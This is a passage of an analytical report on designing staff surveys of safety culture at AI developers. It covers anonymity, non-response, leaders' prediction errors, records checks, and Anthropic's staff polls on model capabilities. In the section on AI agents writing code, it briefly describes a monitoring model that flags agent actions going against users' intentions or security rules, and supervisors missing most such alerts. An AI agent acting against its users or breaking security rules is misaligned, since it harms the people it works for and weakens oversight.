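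Small teams will sometimes fail by chance. If each member of a ten-person team has an 80% chance of agreeing, the team will fall below 70% agreement about one time in eight. In a company with 12 such teams, there is a 79% chance that at least one will fail. A failing result is therefore a reason to ask more questions, but it does not yet prove that the team's manager has frightened people.

### Eight questions adapted from hospitals

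Hospital surveys cover much of what an AI developer needs to know. The questions below address the same subjects but are reworded to suit AI development.

| Subject in hospital surveys | Question for staff at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Staffing and work pace | "For the last model I tested, we had enough time to finish the planned safety tests." (Repeat with "computing power" instead of "time".) |
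| Handoffs | "The version that went into wide use was the version that had been through the final safety tests." |
| Response to error | "My team holds people's mistakes against them." |
| Communication openness | "I could object to a release on safety grounds without fear." |
| Communication about error | "The last time I raised a safety concern, someone told me what came of it." |
| Reporting of safety events | "How many near misses did you see in the past 12 months, and how many of them did someone report?" |
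| Support from supervisors | "In the past 12 months, my manager has asked me to skip or shorten a required safety check." |
| Support from management | "In the past 12 months, leaders have delayed or changed a release because of a safety result." |

**Staffing.** A short-staffed ward needs more nurses, but a testing team may have plenty of people and too few chips, because the company wants the same chips for training. Measure 8.2 of the Code requires signatories to allocate computing power to managing risk, along with people, money and access to information. Time and computing power need separate questions, because a team short of time needs a later launch date and a team short of chips needs a bigger share of the hardware.

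**Handoffs.** Information about a patient may get lost in a hospital handoff, but at an AI developer the model itself can change between research and release, because engineers may keep training it or adjust its safeguards after the testers have finished. The Future of Life Institute asks companies whether they released the same version that went through the final safety evaluations. Asking testers the same question would help check the company's answer.

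"Wide use" should include use inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after its own staff were widely using the model. A question only about public releases would not cover internal use before those tests were finished.

**Response to error.** The question about whether mistakes are held against staff needs the least rewriting, but it will reveal less at an AI developer than in a hospital. A nurse who gives the wrong drug will often find out, but an engineer who sets up a safety test badly may get a reassuring result and never learn that it was wrong, so nobody can hold the mistake against her.

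**Communication openness.** The institute's statement is about raising safety concerns in general, while the adapted question is about holding up a launch, the act likely to cost the company most. An engineer may feel free to report a bug but not to delay a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked towards.

**Communication about error.** California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk and to send each person who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. Nearly all staff who have used the channel should therefore agree with this statement. A low score would suggest that the company is breaking the law or that people don't recognise the updates as an answer.

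**Near misses.** The European Commission defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Staff will need examples, such as a stolen password that someone cancelled in time, or a missing safeguard that someone noticed the night before a launch.

Asking staff how many near misses they *saw* makes the number of reports easier to interpret. Suppose one team saw 40 near misses and reported 30, while another saw 10 and reported 2. The first team reported 75% of what it saw and the second only 20%, yet the first would look 15 times as dangerous from the number of reports alone. The figures will be rough, since two people may count the same event and people who don't look for near misses won't see many.

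The question about supervisors covers what happens to official rules when a deadline is close. Kroll and colleagues describe the loss of the USS Scorpion, an American submarine. The navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's planned overhaul to return it to service faster. The programme for checking submarine hulls already existed, and an executive reading its rules would have found nothing wrong with them.

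**Management.** Hospitals ask whether management's actions show that safety is a top priority, which invites staff to give a general opinion of their leaders. In the adapted question, the developer asks for an example of management acting on bad test results. Ruth, who was in the meeting that delayed a release, would answer yes, and Daniel would say he didn't know of one. The company would then learn that its engineers don't hear about some of its careful decisions. A "no" is harder to interpret, because there may have been no bad results to act on.

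### Using questions about events

Many employees will have had no chance to see a given event, so each of these questions needs the option "I couldn't have seen this". Suppose 200 people answer the question about skipped checks, 120 choose that option, and 48 say it happened. Those 48 are 24% of everyone who answered, but the useful figure is their share of the 80 people who could have known, which is 60%.

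Fifty people who report unfinished tests may also be describing the same release. Their reports then show that this release probably had unfinished tests, but not that this happens often. To learn how often it happens, the company has to ask about several releases by name or check its records.

Questions about events can't replace the questions about fear, because an engineer who has never objected to anything has no event to report and may have kept quiet out of fear.

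### What does not carry over

One of the best-known statements in hospital safety surveys is "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient". It works because staff know what happens to patients and can imagine being one. An AI developer has no good equivalent. An engineer may be happy to use her company's model every day and still believe that the company is careless about biological weapons, because the people those weapons put at risk are mostly not its customers.

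Hospital surveys also leave out subjects that matter at an AI developer, such as protecting models from theft. They don't cover the safety framework either, which staff are expected to understand under the Code. Asking "Do you understand the framework?" would mainly measure confidence, so it is better to describe a test result and ask what the framework requires next. The question should avoid jargon, because people can work safely without knowing the official terms.

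An AI developer can't use the published hospital scores as a standard either. In the American government's experiment, new wording alone shifted scores a long way, and these questions differ much more from the originals. A developer that gets 65% on handoffs can't tell whether that is good. It can compare its own teams, and it can compare this year with last year if it keeps the wording the same.

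### Asking leaders to predict the answers

To find out what leaders know about their staff's views, a company can ask them to guess, for each question, how many out of every 100 testers will agree. The prediction error is their average guess minus the true figure. In this invented example, all figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Statement | Leaders who agree | Leaders' average guess for testers | Testers who agree | Perception gap | Prediction error |
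|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We had enough time to finish the planned safety tests" | 80 | 75 | 40 | +40 | +35 |
| "I could object to a release without fear" | 85 | 50 | 45 | +40 | +5 |
| "Our models are safe from theft" | 40 | 45 | 70 | −30 | −25 |

The first two perception gaps are identical, but the leaders know about the testers' fear and don't know about the shortage of time. Telling them about the shortage might be enough to make them act. Presenting the results again probably won't help with the fear, because they already knew about it and didn't act.

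The leaders are more worried about theft than the testers are, and wrongly assume that the testers share their worry. If the leaders know about undisclosed attacks, the testers could be handling the models less carefully than they would if they knew too.

The leaders' average guess can be right by accident. If half the leaders guess 20%, the other half guess 80%, and the truth is 50%, the average guess is correct although every leader is off by 30 points. The company should also report how far off the typical leader was. Leaders should guess separately for testers and product staff, whose answers may be very different.

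A leader has less reason to flatter herself when she makes a prediction than when she rates her own management, because a prediction has a right answer. Testers could also predict what leaders will say. If they expect complacency but the leaders are worried, the two groups may agree more than either realises. No AI developer has published a test of this method.

### Separate questions about the technology

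Questions about hazard belief should come last, on their own page, so that thinking about catastrophe doesn't affect people's answers about the company. Each should specify the outcome, the period and whose models it covers. One could be, "What is the chance that, in the next five years, a model made by this company will play a major part in killing more than 1,000 people?" Staff would then answer the same question about models made by any company. Someone who gives a high answer only to the second question fears the technology but thinks her employer is comparatively safe.

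The answer options should go up in factors of ten, from "less than 1 in a million" to "more than 1 in 10". *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set limits for different kinds of AI risk, with illustrative limits ranging from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. On an ordinary five-point scale, people whose estimates differed by a factor of 100 could both tick "very unlikely". NASA's managers and engineers, whose estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, might have appeared to agree.

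It would also help to ask staff how much risk they would accept. Two testers may both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 but disagree about whether that is tolerable. Companies give their staff little guidance on this. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they are willing to take.

Some people will reject these questions altogether, as Kroll and colleagues do. They argue that talk of AI as a disaster in itself distracts from how harm arises in particular systems already in use. An engineer who agrees with them needs an option such as "I don't think this question makes sense". Without it, he might tick the lowest probability and look complacent, even if he is very worried about the product he works on.

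### The front line when AI agents write the code

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at leading AI developers. Many frontline staff therefore supervise agents and see less of the work firsthand. Since job titles won't identify these staff, the survey could ask each person whether, in the past month, they have approved an agent's code, given an agent access to a system, or dealt with a warning about an agent.

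People generally make ineffective backups for automation, according to Kroll and colleagues, because those who aren't actively in control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a cyclist whom its software had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the failure of a whole system. An engineer who approves an agent's code could be blamed in the same way.

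Three more statements would cover this work:

- "In the past month, I approved an agent's work without having time to check it properly."
- "I can stop an agent without asking anyone's permission."
- "If an agent I supervised caused an incident, the company would look for causes beyond my own mistakes."

The first adapts the hospital question about staffing. An engineer who reviews ten changes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If agents send her 60, she has eight minutes for each. Her team may be the same size as before, so a question about staff numbers would miss the problem.

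Agents also leave much fuller records than people do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a monitoring model reads the complete conversations of its standard internal coding agents and alerts the company to actions that may go against a user's intentions or break security rules. A company with such a system could compare the alerts with what supervisors report. If it confirmed 200 serious alerts in a month and supervisors remembered seeing five, the supervisors would be unaware of much of what their agents were doing.

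Giving the questionnaire to the agents would not fill this gap, because an agent's answer about whether it can object without fear depends largely on how the company trained it. The answer would reveal little about whether the people in charge listen to objections.

### Can a scorecard capture a culture?

The sociologist Susan Silbey has criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system they can install. Kroll and colleagues apply her criticism to AI, arguing that a safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, habits and balance of power, so adding one of its elements does not reduce risk by a predictable amount. If a company raises its score for speaking up from 60% to 80%, it can't conclude that an accident has become a third less likely, or less likely at all.

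Measurement can also become a formality. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate to argue against a team's majority had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the others saw it as a procedural exercise. A survey will probably have limited effect too if staff see it that way.

An organisation can make an accurate warning useless by changing how it measures the risk. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that brought the bank down. An AI developer that dislikes its survey results could do much the same by rewording the questions.

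These are strong arguments against a single culture score with a pass mark, particularly one that matters to regulators. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers might have to earn "sufficiently high scores" on independent assessments of their safety culture. That requirement would give companies a reason to raise their scores even if their culture didn't improve.

But a questionnaire is only one part of the nuclear assessments that Wasil and colleagues take as their model. The IAEA sends international experts to a plant, where they watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine past decisions. The survey mainly helps the experts decide where to look. If most testers say that their managers have shortened required checks, the experts can ask for the test logs. Silbey's criticism doesn't apply to this use of a survey, because the experts don't have to assume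 that the answers add up to a culture.

Kroll and colleagues also point out that being allowed to raise a concern isn't enough to prevent the harm; the organisation must have agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. A company could apply this to its own survey by setting the questions, and its response to bad answers, before anyone sees the results. For example, it might decide that if fewer than 70% of testers say they had time to finish the planned tests, the next release will wait until someone outside the product team has checked the records.

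## How can the answers be honest and the numbers sound?

Staff will criticise their employer in a survey only if they believe that nobody can trace the criticism back to them. Even honest answers can mislead if many people don't reply, or if executives and engineers understand a question differently. Most remedies for these problems leave the company with less detailed or less precise results.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

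Companies often don't clearly distinguish between anonymous and confidential surveys. In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect an answer with a person, while in a confidential one, somebody could but promises not to.

*The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 7,734 staff in one branch of the FAA. The invitation promised that no one at the agency would see individual answers. A contractor, Cherokee Federal, collected the answers and released figures only for groups of eight or more. The report calls the survey link anonymous, but each employee received a unique link and the weekly reminders went only to people who had not finished, so the survey system must have recorded who had. The answers also sat on a server that the FAA maintained, and although only the contractor had access, an engineer at an AI developer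 would probably ask who held the administrator's password.

With one shared link, somebody could answer ten times to skew the result, which Worthington and colleagues call "ballot-stuffing". Unique links prevent this but can reveal who gave which answers. Single-use codes avoid both problems. The surveyor prints one random code per employee, and people draw them from a box. Each code works once, and nobody knows who drew which. The drawback is that reminders have to go to everyone.

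If a company can't guarantee anonymity, it should say so. *Guidance on Planning your Safety Climate survey*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, advises telling staff how the company will keep their answers confidential and who will have access to them.

### How rank, team and tenure identify a person

Answers to three harmless-looking questions can identify someone who never gave a name. Suppose 600 engineers state which of 20 teams they work in, which of four ranks they hold, and which of five length-of-service bands they fall into. There are 20 × 4 × 5 = 400 possible combinations, an average of 1.5 engineers each. If the engineers were spread across them at random, about 134 (22%) would be alone in their combination, and almost nobody would share one with seven others. If Daniel, the hypothetical training engineer, were the only senior engineer on his team who joined in the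 past year, anyone who saw his row of answers would know it was his.

The FAA survey collected the same three facts. About 17 people replied from each of its two smallest offices. Dividing each office's replies into the six bands for length of service would leave an average of about three people per band, even before dividing them by rank.

Organisations therefore set a minimum size for any group whose results they report:

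| Source of the rule | Smallest group reported |
|---|---|
| AHRQ's guide for American hospitals | 5 |
| FAA survey | 8 |
| Hospitals in New South Wales | 8 |
| Baker panel at BP | 15 |

The New South Wales figure comes from the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Implementing safety culture surveys*. FAA guidance on surveying aircraft maintenance staff also sets the minimum at eight. Worthington and colleagues report a general view that results for fewer than seven people can reveal who they are. None of these numbers has a precise justification, but eight replies is a reasonable minimum for an AI developer, and 15 would be safer for questions about fear of managers.

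A minimum group size does not protect people if a reader can subtract one group from another. Suppose a company reports that 14 of 20 people in a department feel able to object to a release, and elsewhere that 14 of the 19 who have worked there for more than a year feel able to. Both groups meet the minimum, but comparing them reveals that the one newcomer does not feel able to object. To prevent this, the surveyor should decide before the survey which tables it will publish, and check them against one another. For example, it could report results by team and by rank, but never by team and rank together.

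When a team's answers are unanimous, its manager also knows how each person answered. If none of the eight people on a team say they can object without fear, for example, the surveyor could report "under 20%" instead of zero.

Written comments are harder to protect. Worthington and colleagues suggest removing names and reporting comments only if there are at least 20 to 50. That may not be enough at an AI developer, which has tools that could compare a comment's style with years of staff messages. OpenAI's security team reportedly used a version of ChatGPT in a similar way to look for leakers. It would be safer for the surveyor to summarise the comments and never hand over the originals.

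Some teams are too small for these methods. The Clinical Excellence Commission recommends a facilitated discussion for teams of fewer than eight, partly to protect confidentiality. But everyone in a discussion hears who says what, so it suits teams whose members already trust one another. Members of a frightened team would do better to talk to an outsider one at a time. Similarly, if a company has only five or six executives, interviewing them separately would be more informative than adding research managers to enlarge the group.

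### Pressure to protect the company

Anonymity does less to make answers honest when people want their employer to look good. Someone who owns shares, or who believes a worse company would win the race if this one faltered, may soften even an untraceable answer. Questions about specific events leave less room for this than questions about general opinions. Managers' bonuses should not depend on the scores, because managers would then have a reason to coach their teams on how to answer. The pressure to give favorable answers also depends on who will read the results, which the next section covers.

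Efforts to raise the response rate can also add pressure, and HSE warns that people who feel pressed to take part may not answer truthfully. The Clinical Excellence Commission nevertheless suggests displaying response rates on ward information boards. If nine people on a ward of ten have replied, the display could put a lot of pressure on the tenth.

A company could measure how much a survey's sender affects the answers by sending half the invitations, chosen at random, from its human resources department and the other half from a university. Suppose each half produces 180 replies, and 70% of those replying to human resources but 55% of those replying to the university say they could object to a release without fear. The difference of 15 points, give or take ten, would suggest that people tell the company what it wants to hear. It could also mean that different kinds of people replied to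 each sender, so the company should compare the two response rates.

### A gap of 30 points, and the people who did not answer

Suppose a company asks its 30 leaders and 600 engineers whether they agree that "Problems reach decision-makers." All 30 leaders reply, and 27 (90%) agree. Only 360 engineers reply, and 216 of them (60%) agree, so the perception gap is +30 percentage points.

The usual way to estimate the uncertainty from chance is to calculate the standard error of the difference:

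√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 360) = √(0.0030 + 0.0007) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 18 to 42 points. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the leaders because there are so few of them, so getting more engineers to reply would hardly narrow the interval. This formula is also less accurate for small groups in which most people give the same answer. Newcombe's method handles such groups better and gives an interval of about 14 to 38 points.

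These intervals treat the 30 leaders as a sample of the leaders the company might have had. If the company only wants to know what its present leaders think, it has asked them all, so their score has no sampling error. The interval then shrinks to about 27 to 33, provided the engineers who replied are like a random sample of all 600.

The numbers may not be sound, because the formula leaves out the 240 engineers who did not answer. If *r* is the share of them who would have agreed, the engineers' true score is (216 + 240*r*) ÷ 600 and the true gap is 54 − 40*r* points.

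| Silent engineers who would agree | Score for all 600 engineers | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 54 |
| 30% | 48% | 42 |
| 60% | 60% | 30 |
| 90% | 72% | 18 |
| 100% | 76% | 14 |

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 54 points. The two extremes are unlikely, but we can't tell from the replies which of the middle rows is right. The gap is wider than 30 points if the engineers who didn't reply are frightened, and narrower if they are content and busy. Even a 14-point gap means leaders describe things more favourably than engineers do, so non-response alone can't reverse the gap.

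The best remedy is to follow up with a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. Suppose an outside interviewer reaches 40 of the 240, all of them answer, and 18 (45%) agree. The estimate for all the engineers falls to 54% and the gap rises to 36 points. The engineers who didn't reply to the survey now add about six points of uncertainty either way, instead of 20. This only works if the surveyor knows who hasn't replied, so it conflicts with drawing codes from a box. A company could ask everyone to send a separate message when they finish, so that the surveyor knows who has replied but not what they answered.

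A small group of respondents can still resemble everyone else, so HSE goes too far in saying that a low response rate means the results are not valid. But setting a minimum rate offers little protection. The Clinical Excellence Commission recommends at least 30%, and at that rate the 70% who did not respond could move a score by up to 70 points.

Surveyors usually also compare respondents with the whole workforce. In the FAA survey, 2,879 people (37.2%) gave usable replies, and Worthington and colleagues found that replies were spread across offices as expected. But one office accounted for 5.8% of the replies and only 1.0% of the workforce, or roughly 160 replies from an office of about 77 people. Some staff must have picked the wrong office, or the workforce figures must have been wrong. The survey had accidentally left one small office off its list until the morning after the launch, which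 may have contributed. To protect confidentiality, the researchers did not check replies against employment records, so they couldn't correct the error.

Such comparisons also cover only traits the company already knows about. A surveyor who gets too few replies from testers can give each tester's answer more weight. But if frightened testers didn't reply and confident ones did, the weighting would give the confident answers even more influence.

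### Does a question mean the same at every rank?

Suppose leaders and testers all believe that the company finishes its required tests before 80% of releases. Leaders would agree with the statement "we finish our required tests" if they thought it was true at least 70% of the time, while testers would agree only if they thought it was true at least 95% of the time. Every leader would then agree and no tester would, so the survey would show a gap of 100 percentage points even though both groups believe the same thing about how often the tests are finished.

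Survey questions have measurement invariance if they mean the same thing to different groups, so that the groups' scores can be compared. Researchers test this by fitting the same statistical model to each group and requiring more of the model to be identical at each step. They first check that the questions form the same scales in both groups, then that each question is equally strongly related to its scale. Finally, they check that people with the same underlying view give the same average answer to each question, whichever group they belong to. The questions put to leaders and testers in the example would fail this last check, which they must pass for a fair comparison of averages.

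Junya Zhu, a health services researcher, ran this test on physicians' and nurses' answers to a safety climate survey in six Chinese hospitals. The questions passed the last step on six of the nine subjects. They failed on the other three, including staffing, but this made little difference to the conclusions about how the two professions differed. That is encouraging for hospital surveys, but the study compared professions rather than ranks, so the same may not hold for executives and engineers.

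People can answer the same question by different standards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked people how much AI tools had raised the value of their work. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If so, staff elsewhere may have had the same experience with AI but given higher figures.

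An AI developer with 30 leaders can't run the statistical test, which typically needs at least 100 people in each group. It can use two simpler checks:

- It can ask ten leaders and ten engineers to think aloud as they answer. If the leaders take "required tests" to mean those in the safety framework and the engineers think of their team's checklist, the question needs rewriting.
- It can describe an imaginary company to everybody and ask them to rate it. Suppose 80% of leaders but only 60% of engineers call that company careful. Since both groups have read the same description, the 20 points show a difference in standards. A similar gap in their ratings of their own company would then be weak evidence that they see it differently.

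### Protecting each answer with a coin toss

Some questions are too dangerous to answer truthfully, even in a survey that looks anonymous. One example is "In the past 12 months, I have reported a safety test as complete when it was not." *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, protects people without requiring them to trust the surveyor.

In one version, each person privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes, because the coin may have produced it.

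The surveyor can still work out the total. If *p* is the true share of "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is

½*p* + ½ × ½ = ½*p* + ¼.

If 45% of the answers are "yes", then ½*p* = 0.20 and *p* = 40%.

This method is less precise than a direct question because the surveyor doubles the observed share to get the estimate, which also doubles the error. With 360 replies, the standard error is 2 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 360), or 5.2 points, compared with 2.6 for a direct question. A company would need about four times as many replies to get the same precision. With 30 leaders, the 95% interval would extend roughly 36 points either way, so the method is no use for measuring the gap between leaders and engineers. It works best for a single question asked of all frontline staff.

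The protection is also incomplete. In this example, if a person answers "yes", there is a 67% chance that their true answer is "yes", compared with 40% for someone picked at random. If the company asks the same person the same question every month, with new coin flips each time, it will eventually learn their true answer.

The method also works only if people follow the instructions. An engineer who understands the arithmetic may trust it more than a promise from management, but a nervous one may still refuse to say "yes" when the coin toss requires it. If one person in ten says "no" regardless of the coin, the observed share of "yes" answers drops from 45% to 40.5%, and the estimate drops from 40% to 31%.

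### Who should run the survey?

A company that runs its own survey already has a staff list and can start quickly, but staff know that it can identify them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about using Claude. It recruited 68 through posts in internal channels and 64 by directly messaging 207 members of 20 teams it had chosen, a response rate of 31%. The answers were not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledged that staff might have exaggerated Claude's benefits and that people with strong opinions were more likely to take part, and it said that future research would benefit from anonymous answers. These flaws would matter more if the survey asked staff about a statement such as "I could object to a release without fear" than they do in a survey about coding tools.

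A hired firm can use the staff list and withhold the raw answers from the company, as Cherokee Federal did. But the company pays the firm, and the firm may want to be hired again.

*Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes how Britain's nuclear regulator commissioned academics at the University of Manchester to design a survey for the whole industry. All 17 organisations that run the country's nuclear sites took part. The academics tested the questions on 952 people in eight organisations, revised them, and then collected 3,480 replies from 15 organisations. Each organisation received a private report comparing it with the rest.

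The academics also asked the regulator's inspectors to rate each organisation's safety performance. Organisations with high ratings scored significantly better on all six dimensions of the survey than those with low ratings. This avoids shared-source bias, but it still compares two sets of opinions, and Shaw is one of the regulator's inspectors.

An outside group can survey a company's staff without the company's permission. It doesn't get a staff list, though, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative can't calculate a response rate for its survey.

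| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Can reach everyone quickly | Can identify respondents |
| A hired firm | Can reach everyone and withhold raw answers | Depends on the company for money |
| Academics | Can compare companies and publish their methods | Slow, and need the companies to cooperate |
| An outside group | Needs nobody's permission | Can't tell who is missing |

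The British arrangement looks the most promising for AI developers. Several companies would give academics their staff lists, and a contract would bar the academics from giving the companies raw answers but let them publish their methods. The regulator is open to other industries using its questions for non-commercial purposes, but Shaw warns that the results may be inaccurate unless an academic partner retests the questions in the new setting.

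### How Anthropic polled its own researchers

Anthropic has already used staff polls as evidence in safety decisions, and it reported them in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The polls were about what its models can do, not about the company, but they had several of the flaws described above.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic asked seven researchers whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's work. None thought it could, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

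Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and used their answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

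METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the least alarming answer in the poll was "unlikely", which meant any chance below 50%, so an answer from an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as reassuring. Staff also read that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model needed stricter safeguards, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, an option for a chance below 1%, and a better description of how much access respondents had had to the model.

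METR also criticised the follow-up, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but had seen only summaries of the conversations. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had miscounted. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was that 15 of the 16 thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold.

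Following up with only one side biases the result even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose a conversation changes the minds of one in five people, whatever they said first. If Anthropic had talked to all 16, it could have expected one of the five who first answered positively to change to "unlikely" and two of the other 11 to change the other way, leaving about six positive answers. Talking only to the five would leave about four.

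The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers had all said "unlikely", as many as 17% of all researchers might have disagreed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence, such as its own tests, and thought the poll inadequate.

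In the next poll, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and didn't follow up with any of them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The system card doesn't say how the company chose the 18. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered the numbers, as it had in the previous poll, although that time the company had talked only to the people whose numbers could go down.

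Anthropic later gave staff polls less prominence. For Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied most on its staff's daily experience of the model, and gave examples of mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. The AI research sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 report no poll. Daily use is richer evidence than a poll answer, but outsiders can't check how the company turned thousands of impressions into one judgement. Publishing the examples with a larger, anonymous poll would have been better than either alone.

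### Checking the answers against records

The FAA's guidance for maintenance staff warns that people who fear blame may not answer honestly, and advises comparing survey results with reports, audits and observations. An AI developer has at least four useful kinds of records, but all of them can mislead.

| Record | Reassuring figure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of reporting channels | Few reports | Staff may be afraid to report, or may not know how |
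| Time to resolution | Concerns closed quickly | Someone may have dismissed them without investigating |
| Overruled objections | None | People may have stopped objecting, or nobody wrote the objections down |
| Exits | Few safety staff leave | They may be waiting for their shares to vest |

If half of a team's members say in the survey that they saw a near miss, but the team filed no reports all year, the company should ask the team why.

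Times to resolution often leave out the worst cases. Suppose staff raised ten concerns, the company closed eight of them in five days each, and the other two have been open for 200 days. The average time to resolution is five days because it excludes the two open cases. The company should also report how many cases are still open and for how long, and ask the people who raised the closed ones whether anyone dealt with the problem.

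Overruled objections are the most interesting of the four records and probably the least complete, because many people drop an objection once a decision is going against them. Some disagreements are still recorded. A review by Anthropic's own Claude model of the company's August 2026 risk report described the decision to raise the risk level as "genuinely contested inside the company", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Senior people argued on both sides. A log of such disputes would be more useful if it recorded each objector's role, what they wanted, and what happened afterwards. A high number of overruled objections could be a good sign, because it shows people still object.

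Few people leave in any one year, and the number fluctuates. If 10% of staff leave in a normal year, a safety team of 20 would lose four or more people about one year in eight by chance alone. Four resignations are a reason to interview those who left, preferably through an outsider and after they have received their final pay.

Records and answers will sometimes contradict each other. If 60% of testers say they did not finish the planned tests but the log shows every test as complete, the testers may have been thinking of tests that someone removed from the plan, or someone may have marked unfinished tests as complete. The company can find out by picking a few tests at random and asking to see the results.

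## Who should see the results?

An AI developer's staff, executives and board should see the results in detail. Regulators should be able to ask for them, and the public should get a summary that an outsider has checked. Each wider audience makes a bad result harder to hide, but also gives people more reason to avoid producing one. An engineer who owns shares may answer less frankly if investors will see the figures than if only the board will.

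### Staff

Staff who see the results can notice when a summary of their own answers is wrong, and they learn what their colleagues think. If 55% of testers say they couldn't object to a release, a tester who had kept quiet learns she is in the majority and may speak up sooner next time.

The main argument against sharing all the results with staff is that a chart 5,000 employees can open will probably reach a journalist and end up in the news. A low score for one team can also lead people to try to identify who gave it, though reporting scores only for groups above a minimum size reduces that risk.

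American hospitals now have to state whether they share the results of their safety culture surveys. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2025) asks them to answer yes or no to 25 statements about safety. To answer yes to one of these, a hospital must survey its safety culture every year, or every two years with short surveys of selected units in between. It must also share the results with its governing board and staff, and use them to reduce harm in particular units.

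The measure is still in force. The first scores were due in the October 2026 update to Medicare's hospital comparison website, which appeared on 12 November, according to HCAHPS's *What's New* (2026). CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) does not list it among the measures being dropped.

The public will learn little from these scores. CMS's *Public Reporting Preview Help Guide* (2026) explains that a hospital earns a point for a group of statements only if it says yes to all of them, and that the website shows only the total out of five. A hospital with 20 of the 25 practices in place scores 0 if it misses one in each group, while a hospital that follows only the five practices in a single group scores 1. Only a score of 5 confirms that a hospital claims to share its survey results, and no score shows what those results were.

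CMS has no plans to publish the individual answers, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *New ‘structural’ patient safety measure for hospitals*. Hospitals lose part of their annual payment increase if they don't report, but not if they report a low score. That removes one reason to lie, although a hospital may still want to look good on the website. The American Hospital Association objected that CMS had not tested the measure enough and that the practices it covers may have little to do with patients' outcomes.

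### Executives

Executives control the budgets and deadlines that staff complain about, so a survey that never reaches them can't change much. Hospital accreditation rules reflect this. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, requires leaders to measure safety culture regularly with valid and reliable tools. *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (Stanton, 2025) reports that the commission's new performance goals, effective January 2026, added no requirements.

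But executives also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they may explain it away or try to work out who gave the critical answers. Whoever ran the survey should therefore send the tables to the executives and the board at the same time, so that executives can't edit them first.

Even well-meaning executives can do damage if they ask about problems and then don't solve them. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a programme in which senior managers visited the front line, asked staff what needed improving, and worked with them to fix it. Nineteen randomly chosen hospitals ran the programme for 18 months in 56 work areas. Tucker and Singer compared these with 138 work areas in 48 other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *"Management By Walking Around" may hurt outcomes*.

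On average, the programme made nurses in the participating areas more negative about how well their area was improving, compared with nurses elsewhere. Results were better where managers started with easy problems, probably because more of them got solved, and where a senior manager was responsible for making sure problems were solved. Choosing the most valuable problems first did not help.

Tucker and Singer measured nurses' opinions, not injuries. Visits from senior managers may have raised nurses' expectations, so the same ward looked worse to them afterwards. The random selection makes the average effect fairly trustworthy, but hospitals chose for themselves between easy and hard problems, and those that chose easy ones may have been better run to begin with.

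Like these visits, a survey invites people to describe problems to their superiors. The Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* quotes advice to act on known problems instead of collecting reports that nobody can act on. If an AI developer's testers have complained for a year about a shortage of chips, the developer would do better to get them more chips before surveying them about the shortage.

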